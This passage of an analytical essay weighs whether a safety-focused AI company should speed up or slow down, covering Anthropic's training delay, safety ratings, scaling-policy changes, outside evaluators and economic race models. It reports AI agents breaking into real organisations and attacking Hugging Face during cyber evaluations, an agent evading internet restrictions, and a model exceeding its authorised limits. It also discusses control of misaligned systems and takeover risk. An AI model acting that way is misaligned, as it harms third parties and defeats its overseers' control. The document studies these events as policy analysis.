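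Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start training. The complaint is fair, although the post also gives some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing of 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and false statements in such filings carry legal risk. But rivals who can't check a delay have less reason to copy it, and they may suspect that Anthropic needed the six weeks anyway.

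Which step a company delays also matters. When Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, it gave up sales and part of its commercial lead. But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one, so a late release doesn't necessarily slow the approach of transformative AI. Delaying training or limiting the company's internal use of a model does slow it. Of Anthropic's two big delays in 2026, the shorter one probably added more time for preparation.

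### The 14-day wait

Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve its successors. During the wait, researchers may use the model for safety and security work once the company has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, and compares the idea to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

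A 14-day wait doesn't set the company back by 14 days, because its researchers can carry on with the previous model. The loss depends on how much faster they would have worked with the new one. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of W days costs

W·(1 − 1/k) days

of progress. Fourteen days amounts to 15% of a three-month lead, but the real cost is only that high if the old model is practically useless by comparison.

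| Speed of research with the new model | Cost of 14 days | Cost of 60 days | Cost of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

So the rule causes little delay while AI is only a modest help to researchers, and a lot once AI does most of the work. This suits a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, since it has the most effect when people most need the time. It also means that following the rule voluntarily causes little delay today. At a 20% speedup, Anthropic loses about two days for each new frontier model.

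In the last row, a company that adopted the 90-day wait alone could lose 72 days with each model, more than the nine-week median lead, so it would probably fall behind after a single model. If the law applied the same wait to every American frontier company, their order wouldn't have to change, and the wait would instead reduce their longer lead over Chinese developers. Even that lead would shrink quickly if the companies trained several new frontier models a year and each brought a fivefold speed-up.

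The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam says the proposal's weak point is the regulator. He says Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it. Tech Trenches objects more to the voluntary version, in which Anthropic itself decides whether research counts as safety or capability work. Much of the alignment research described earlier also makes models more useful, so even an honest company would find that distinction hard to make.

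### When to wait, and how much to keep

*Planning for AGI and beyond* and Anthropic's essays say little about how a company should use a lead of a few months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* is much more specific. It summarises a plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, a situation the plan's originators call Plan C. They describe the plan as a very rough draft and assume that the company's leaders are willing to make large sacrifices to slow down for several months.

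The company in the plan keeps training stronger models until it has AI that could automate both AI research and the accompanying safety work. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy and good at safety research. After that, it hands over to the AI nearly all the work of building safer successors. It waits until then to pause because stronger models do more safety research per month, so a month of pause produces more safety research at the end than at the beginning.

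Gan's model supports the opposite conclusion, because a late pause leaves the earlier steps of the takeoff unprotected. The roadmap's late pause makes sense only if the risk in those steps is fairly low, an assumption that, as the distillation points out, the roadmap never states explicitly. The roadmap expects developers to be able to control the weaker systems, meaning that even misaligned systems could be stopped from doing serious damage. It accepts some risk of losing control early in exchange for more time later. If control fails sooner than expected, the company will not safely reach the stage for which it saved its lead.

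Under the roadmap, the company should also keep part of its lead in reserve. After the handover, the AI systems still have to build their successors while competitors race to catch up. If the safe methods are slow or expensive, competitors in a hurry won't adopt them, and a leader with no lead left may have to drop them too. A company that has a three-month lead and keeps one month in reserve has about nine weeks to spend, and a delay like Anthropic's would take more than two thirds of that time.

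A company with an unusually long lead has time to pause early as well as late. If Chinese progress comes mostly from stolen American models and methods, the leader can also slow down early and keep almost all of its lead, because the developers behind it slow down too. In that case, the roadmap suggests, American companies might just go as fast as China would by default. Theft can also wipe out a lead of several months in a day. Protecting model weights, one of Anthropic's two main reasons for its delay, is therefore a sensible use of part of a lead, since it helps to keep the rest.

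The plan's originators write that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome *even if* a responsible leader follows the plan, because the time and resources are too limited for a high degree of safety. They also expect companies to do something much less reasonable in practice. This is consistent with Lifland's view that making the risk very small would take many years. A lead of a few months might lower the risk by a worthwhile amount, but it is unlikely to solve the problem.

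A company can also wait for longer than its lead lasts if it is willing to be overtaken. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a plan for a hypothetical developer called Magma, counts being willingly overtaken among the outcomes that would end its planning period, along with a long coordinated pause and the automation of its research staff. The AI2040 roadmap also considers this option, in which the company would stop improving its models, put everything into safety, and offer the results to whoever overtakes it. Giving up so much would also show governments and competitors that the company's worries are sincere. One objection is that a careless competitor might not use the results properly. The roadmap takes this seriously, but warns that the argument is suspiciously convenient for a company that would like to stay in front.

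### Speeding up in order to wait

The discussion so far has been about a company that already has a lead, but advocates of acceleration argue that the company should go faster to get one. Rushing and then waiting can be worthwhile because it moves months of preparation to a later stage, when researchers have better models to study.

Suppose a company builds its next systems *a* months sooner, and its rivals respond by building theirs *r* months sooner. The company's lead grows by only *a* − *r* months. If it uses all of that gain to wait, the decisive system still arrives *r* months earlier than it otherwise would have.

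The earlier five-year example, with weak models for three years and capable ones for two, roughly illustrates how this affects the risk.

| What happens after a three-month speed-up | Change in risk if it removes early months | Change in risk if it removes late months |
|---|---|---|
| The company carries on without waiting | +0.2 points | +1.6 points |
| Rivals don't react, and the company waits three months | −1.3 points | 0 |
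| Rivals gain one month, and the company waits two | −0.8 points | +0.5 points |

The early version of the plan does well as long as the company really waits, and it still works if rivals respond moderately. The table overstates the plan's benefits because it treats the waiting months as equally useful to everyone who works on safety, although only people with access to the company's unreleased model could study it. The company must also still be ahead when the wait begins, know that it is ahead, and be willing to stop when it could make a great deal of money by carrying on.

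In the late version, the company gives up useful months now for equally useful months later, so at best it breaks even. Amodei thinks today's models are already well worth studying, which would put a speed-up in late 2026 in the right-hand column. A company that agrees with him can still use whatever lead it already has. But the extra waiting time doesn't justify speeding up to gain a longer lead, so the company's case for doing so has to rest on being safer than the developer it would displace.

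## Whether safety-focused organisations behave differently

A company that speeds up to lead assumes that it is safer than whoever would lead in its place. The difference in risk between the two is the risk gap, g. The company may also make other developers safer by its example, which is its influence, u. Nobody can observe either number, since no developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so people judge companies by what they have done so far. Past behaviour is an imperfect guide, because a company that behaves well when a mistake would only embarrass it might behave differently when the decisive system is almost finished and a rival is a few weeks behind.

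### The gap in outside ratings

The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table compares the scores of five of these companies with their scores in the *AI Safety Index* (2025). An A is worth 4 points.

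| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F |

Anthropic comes first, but its lead over OpenAI is less than a fifth of its lead over xAI. There is no agreed way to turn these grades into probabilities of catastrophe. As a rough illustration, if the 15-point risk gap in the worked example is the gap between Anthropic and xAI, and risk falls linearly as the score rises, Anthropic's risk would be about 10 points lower than Meta's, 5 lower than Google DeepMind's and 3 lower than OpenAI's.

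In the worked example, a three-month speed-up was justified only if the gap was at least 10 points. On these figures, Anthropic could justify one if it displaced xAI and would break even if it displaced Meta. But only OpenAI and Google held first place on Epoch AI's scores between August 2025 and June 2026. With a gap of 3 points, the extra 5% chance of leading removes only 0.15 points of risk, while the lost preparation adds 0.5.

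The overall score also includes topics that have little to do with catastrophe, such as watermarking and user privacy. In existential safety, the domain most relevant to this question, Anthropic and OpenAI received the same grade, and the reviewers judged even the industry's constructive attempts "entirely inadequate". If most of the danger comes from problems that no company knows how to solve, a company can remove only a small part of it by being more careful.

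Tests of the models themselves give less stable results. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published evaluations of each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini aligned as well as its own models or better, but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. A few months later, the Center for AI Safety ran its own tests and reported in *AI Safety Newsletter #66* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored best on safety, while Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability benchmarks but trailed other frontier models on safety. All of these models are now old. The safest model can evidently change from one generation to the next, so a company can't assume that its rival's next system will be more dangerous than its own.

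### The previous safer developer

OpenAI's history is a reason to expect the gap to shrink with time. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit, partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and that status helped to attract Miles Brundage, who later advised the company on its readiness for AGI. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. When Brundage resigned that October, it disbanded the AGI readiness team too. By then it had already lost the majority of its most safety-conscious employees, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI.

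An April Fools' post, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, proposed that worried researchers leave and start a safer lab whose nonprofit board could fire the chief executive. OpenAI had such a board in 2023, and when it fired chief executive Sam Altman, he returned within days.

The law still protects some of OpenAI's original intention. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about the restructuring, the most important one requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions.

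OpenAI's drift doesn't prove that Anthropic will drift too, and Anthropic's founders watched it happen from inside OpenAI. But Anthropic also needs money and faces the same competitors, so anyone estimating g for a system that may be two or five years away should probably use a smaller number than the gap they see today.

### Promises about stopping

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that was too risky until its safeguards were strong enough. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3.

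In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company hadn't kept this promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted that, but pointed out that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing.

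A much bigger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had already moved in this direction with its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges, and urged Anthropic to reverse its own change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

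Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had defended frequent revisions in advance. He compared safety frameworks to the first version of a software product, released early and improved as the company learns. He thought critics should pay less attention to a framework's lack of rigour and more to how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions. This is a good defence of changing how the safety levels work, since nobody in 2023 knew how best to test for dangerous capabilities. It is less convincing as a defence of dropping the pledge to pause, because a condition about competitors reflects the company's position in the race and has little to do with what it has learned about the risks.

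The condition matters for g because leads are short. Suppose the whole 15-point gap came from Anthropic's willingness to stop, and a "significant lead" meant three months. Only one of the six leads in Epoch AI's data from August 2025 to June 2026 lasted that long. If Anthropic's leads were similar, it would stop in about one case in six, and the gap would average 2.5 points. A defender of acceleration could answer that a company that stops only when it is well ahead has a reason to get well ahead. That argument is consistent, but it makes the company's safety depend on a lead that has been rare recently.

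Anthropic has sometimes done more than its policy requires. It held back its Mythos-class models for four months, and it postponed a training run by six weeks even though it had no clear evidence of a three-month lead.

Another test of the policy may already have come, over its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading her colleagues' November report, thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against the policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

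### The frontier Anthropic wasn't going to push

Another dispute is over whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from a conversation with Amodei believing that this was company policy. The writer Gwern Branwen, who talked to Amodei in October 2022, similarly understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best models and wait for somebody else to release better ones first. In an early interview, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other people's.

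In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its rivals' models. Critics thought the company had either exaggerated or abandoned its policy. They also cited its leaked 2023 investor pitch, in which it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

Defenders replied that Claude 3 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most tests, and worse than a newer version of GPT-4. They thought the pitch might have meant getting too far ahead for newcomers to catch up, while staying level with OpenAI. Several Anthropic employees said that staying behind had never been an explicit commitment, though it could be described as a strategic priority for a while. One of them had looked into the strategy before joining and understood it as thinking carefully about when to release models.

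Even if misunderstanding explains all of this, the episode counts against a large g, because well-informed people talked to the chief executive about the most important part of the company's strategy and misjudged what it would do within two years. The fast, careful developer asks outsiders to trust a similar intention, to stop or slow down when the systems become dangerous. They have reason to discount that intention if the developer hasn't made it a binding written commitment.

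### Incidents and investors

Anthropic's models have also caused harm in tests. In July 2026 the company disclosed that some of them had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published a month later, explains that such evaluations are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, run many thousands of times, and use models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic set new rules for its testing partners and then resumed outside testing.

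The explanation is reasonable, but it would excuse OpenAI almost as well, since its agents were also in a cybersecurity evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's incident was much larger. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has sued the company. He alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet. Anthropic's record looks better on the public evidence, but counting incidents makes companies that look for and disclose them seem worse.

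Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, so its earlier record is limited evidence of how it will behave under pressure from public shareholders. The offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, Tech Trenches reports. Investors seem not to have minded so far. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. But Anthropic had released new models ten days before the listing, and the delay affected a product that customers weren't expecting yet. Shareholders may react differently if caution means withdrawing a model that is already earning money.

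### The race to the top

A small difference in risk between a safety-focused company and its rivals might not matter if the company did most of its good by influencing other developers. Amodei describes several ways Anthropic does this. Other companies adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. They also imitate practices that help it recruit, and sometimes practices that customers or the media like. When Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of risk, the public can oversee the whole industry better. He thinks people underestimate these effects because they are decentralised and often implicit. He admits that they are stronger when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field.

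Safety frameworks are the clearest example. Anthropic's was the first, and Obsolete reports that other leading companies then wrote their own. OpenAI had a Preparedness team and framework by December 2023. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now have frameworks too.

Anthropic was still well behind OpenAI when it published its framework. The best-known success of the race to the top therefore came from a company in second place or lower, which had published a good idea that rivals could easily copy. This success is evidence for u, but not for the part of u that requires going faster.

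Rivals copied the form more readily than the substance. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to stop a release. It also connects the latest updates with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so Anthropic's example can't take all the credit. If the race to the top were the strongest force in the industry, the followers' grades should be rising. Between December and July, Meta's rose, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's fell slightly, and xAI's fell a lot. (The institute added indicators for military use and major incidents in July, so the two sets of scores aren't fully comparable.)

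Companies can also follow each other in weakening their safety commitments. OpenAI introduced its clause about less careful rivals ten months before Anthropic made its own pledge conditional. Nobody has shown that one change caused the other, and both companies may have been responding to the same pressure. Still, a full estimate of u would have to subtract the cases in which a respected company makes it easier for others to lower their standards.

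#### Support for regulation

A company might also influence its rivals by supporting laws that bind them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says Anthropic supported SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, which require developers to be more open about their safety work. He now wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He is encouraged that other companies are beginning to accept positions Anthropic has held for years.

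Critics accuse Anthropic of working to weaken stronger bills, including California's SB 1047 in 2024 and an earlier version of RAISE, before it supported these ones. Amodei explains the company's general approach by saying that the risks were still too unclear in 2023 and 2024, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. That is a respectable argument about how to write laws, but a company that disliked regulation would make the same argument.

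Anthropic's rival OpenAI has called for global institutions that could slow development, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. However, the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated commitments. It noted that earlier support for a pause from the companies, including Anthropic, applied only if many developers in several countries stopped at once under terms nobody had defined.

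The laws may also achieve less than they seem to. In his essay on Amodei's November proposals, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its scaling policy, which he describes as the one "for real". He worries that a less willing company could meet a requirement to assess risks without taking it seriously.

### Embedded evaluators

The commitment to embedded evaluators is the best recent test of influence, because both the promise and the result are public. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. The idea wasn't entirely new to either company. METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw passages redacted from the public version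 and received answers to more than two dozen questions. OpenAI had called outside assessments critical in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and had let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information.

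Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out OpenAI's terms for the outside evaluators it chose: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic agreed with METR a week later.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, data and records, depending on the assessor; no access to internal Slack |
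| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | A narrow agreed subject for each assessor; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't pre-approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

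Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to the promise, but its terms for newer partners don't, since evaluators at its lowest level of access need approval to publish. OpenAI's terms fall well short of it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself called the scope of METR's work "less expansive" than METR had proposed. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

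Tomek Korbak, one of the programme's critics, was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation until the company fired him and two other safety researchers in October. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, but the three believe it fired them for safety advocacy, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

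Giving evaluators good access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. METR had deep access for its report on how fast Anthropic was progressing, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His argument is sound but incomplete. It also shows a conflict within the race to the top, because publishing more lets outsiders judge the risk but may speed up the field.

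Evaluators also have to think about their future access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on Hugging Face, but told readers that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They had also delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than human researchers.

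OpenAI copied Anthropic's announcement within a day and adopted a weaker version of its practice within about two months, which has some value. In the worked example, lowering the risk at every other developer by one percentage point reduced the total risk by 0.75 points. Suppose evaluators eventually achieve this, half the credit belongs to Anthropic's example, and a quarter of its influence depended on being at the very front. Then about 0.09 points count in favour of going faster, against 0.5 points for three lost months of preparation. One could defend larger fractions, but rivals copied the safety frameworks when Anthropic was far behind, so it is difficult to argue that most of its influence depends on being first.

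### What OpenAI's pauses mean

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), it reported that it had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks, after limited use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. In August it announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and most other use of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

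The timing of these decisions only partly supports the view, which a supporter of Anthropic might take, that they resulted from the race to the top. The suspension in July and the pause in August came before Amodei's first essay on pacing, and they followed OpenAI's own failures. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos earlier in the year may have made such restraint more respectable, but OpenAI had just attacked another company by accident and had plenty of other reasons to stop, including lawsuits. The evaluator pledge is much better evidence of influence, because OpenAI made it on the same day and in nearly the same terms.

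The pauses are stronger evidence that g is smaller than many people assumed. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue when it saw something alarming, as a safety-focused developer is supposed to. But it had less excuse for being surprised, and pausing after an accident shows less care than avoiding it. Amodei, by contrast, said no incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay, although the attack on Hugging Face had helped change his mind about pace.

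This difference matters most if the first serious failure leaves no chance to correct course. Suppose that two thirds of dangerous cases come with a visible warning, and that OpenAI would then stop as reliably as Anthropic. If the 15-point gap remains only in the other third, g averages 5 points, half of what the worked example needs. To argue for a larger number, a defender of acceleration has to believe either that warnings will be rare or that OpenAI will ignore them when more money is at stake. Both are possible, but Anthropic now has shareholders too and might also ignore warnings.

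## How one more fast competitor changes the race

The race effect, e, is the extra risk created when rivals cut their safety work to keep up with a faster company. In the worked example, a race effect of half a point was enough to make acceleration harmful overall. Nobody can measure the effect directly, so economists and AI researchers have built models of the race. The results differ on the size of the effect and sometimes on its direction.

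### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

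Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, they are in equilibrium when both choose a safety level of 50%. The risk of disaster is then 50%. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, which adds half a point to its chance of winning safely because only half of wins are safe. But it also makes the wins it would have had anyway less safe. Those occur in half of cases, so its chance of winning safely falls by half a point. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change. If both chose any higher safety level, the gain would be larger than the loss,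 and both would cut safety.

In general, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of µ divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the risk of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
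|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

A third team raises the risk in every column, at both levels of enmity. But when capability matters much more than caution and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team gives up just enough safety to stop the second from overtaking it, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity.

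Under this last rule, the model's race effect is harmful when a company catches up with the leader and helpful when the leader pulls away. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, so that its safety level is 40%. If a careful company in second place speeds up and narrows the gap to 0.3, the leader cuts its safety level to 30% and the risk rises by ten percentage points. If the careful company is itself the leader and extends its lead from 0.3 to 0.4, it can raise its safety level.

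Armstrong and colleagues treat all teams alike, but their rules also determine what happens if one team always takes every precaution. The results below assume an enmity of 1, µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities.

| Teams in the race | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| One ordinary team | 0% |
| One ordinary team and one careful team | 12% |
| Two ordinary teams | 50% |
| Two ordinary teams and one careful team | 50% |
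| Three ordinary teams | 67% |

An ordinary team with no rivals takes every precaution, because it wins anyway. If a careful team joins, the ordinary team lowers its safety to 82% and wins two thirds of the time. Replacing one of two ordinary teams with a careful one reduces the risk from 50% to 12%, but adding a careful team to the two barely changes the risk, because the new team wins less than 4% of the time and the others lower their safety from 50% to 48%. The careful team could win more often by cutting its own safety, but then it would be no more careful than the others.

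A careful company therefore does a lot of good if it replaces a reckless one, but very little if it only adds another competitor. The model understates the good that careful entrants can do because it leaves out ways to help without winning, such as publishing safety research or influencing laws.

### Caring who wins

Much of the danger in this model comes from the enmity between teams. A company that worries mainly about catastrophe should be quite happy for a rival to build safe AI, and *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post on LessWrong, works out what follows. Two players each divide a fixed amount of resources between safety and capability. Spending more on capability makes a player more likely to win but less likely to succeed safely. A player should move resources from safety to capability only if

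(relative fall in its chance of being safe) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins

The loss on the right compares the value a player expects if the rival wins with the value it expects if it wins. Suppose, as in the worked example, that a careful company's AI carries a 15% risk and its rival's carries 30%. The company can raise its chance of winning from 20% to 21% by taking people off safety work. If it values the rival's safe AI as much as its own, this is worthwhile only if its AI's risk rises by less than about 0.7 percentage points. If it values the rival's safe AI half as much, it would accept a rise of up to 2.4 points. If it values the two safe AIs equally and the rival is the safer company, it should never give up safety for speed.

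This finding about incentives is encouraging, but it applies only to a company that doesn't mind losing the race. Anthropic's shareholders may well consider a safe AI built by OpenAI worth much less than half as much as one built by Anthropic.

The post's example shows that a dangerous rival doesn't automatically justify more speed. In the example, a player that moves resources to capability trades safety at a constant rate for a better chance of winning, until it is as reckless as its rival and has an even chance. With a commenter's correction, the calculation shows that the player should speed up only if its chance of winning starts below 25%, however reckless the rival is. The 25% figure depends on the assumption that the rate of the trade-off is constant.

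Another commenter used the post to explain the result about knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory once the teams know their capabilities. Real companies are never that sure who will win, and the company that finishes second can still earn a lot, so the commenter thought that more information about rivals probably isn't a problem. A third reader thought both models left out the main pressure, which comes from the many rounds before the last one. A company that falls slightly behind this year earns less and can afford fewer researchers next year. This seems closer to how AI companies compete, and it gives even a company with no enmity towards its rivals a reason to hurry.

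### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

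Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI is no longer worth it for them. In the Harris School of Public Policy's account (2026), where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Suppose AGI is worth 20 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% whoever builds it. A firm that is certain to win can expect 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going ahead anyway, the firm can expect −30 if it stays out and −23 if it joins with an even chance of winning. Joining is still better for the firm than staying out even if it raises everybody's risk from 30% to 36%.

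*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms race despite an expected loss. It proposes that governments make developers liable for the damage their systems cause. A company could not pay damages after human extinction, but the same alignment failures could also cause smaller disasters, and the fear of paying for those might deter the company from releasing an unsafe system at all.

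Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. With few firms, the extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend part of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, they make it more dangerous. A careful company that wants to raise another few billion dollars would need to know whether the industry is above that number, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't claim to know.

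The result that a careful entrant does harm depends on assuming that a fixed pool of resources gets split more ways. Two other results are encouraging. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and a government project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect. Both require rivals to believe the promise, and Anthropic's promises became harder to believe in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

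### How rivals respond

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the takeoff model Gan used to value a month of preparation. Each lab now chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps its ordinary business and one also wins a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

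| Labs | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under the common rule that suits them best | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three, under a common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

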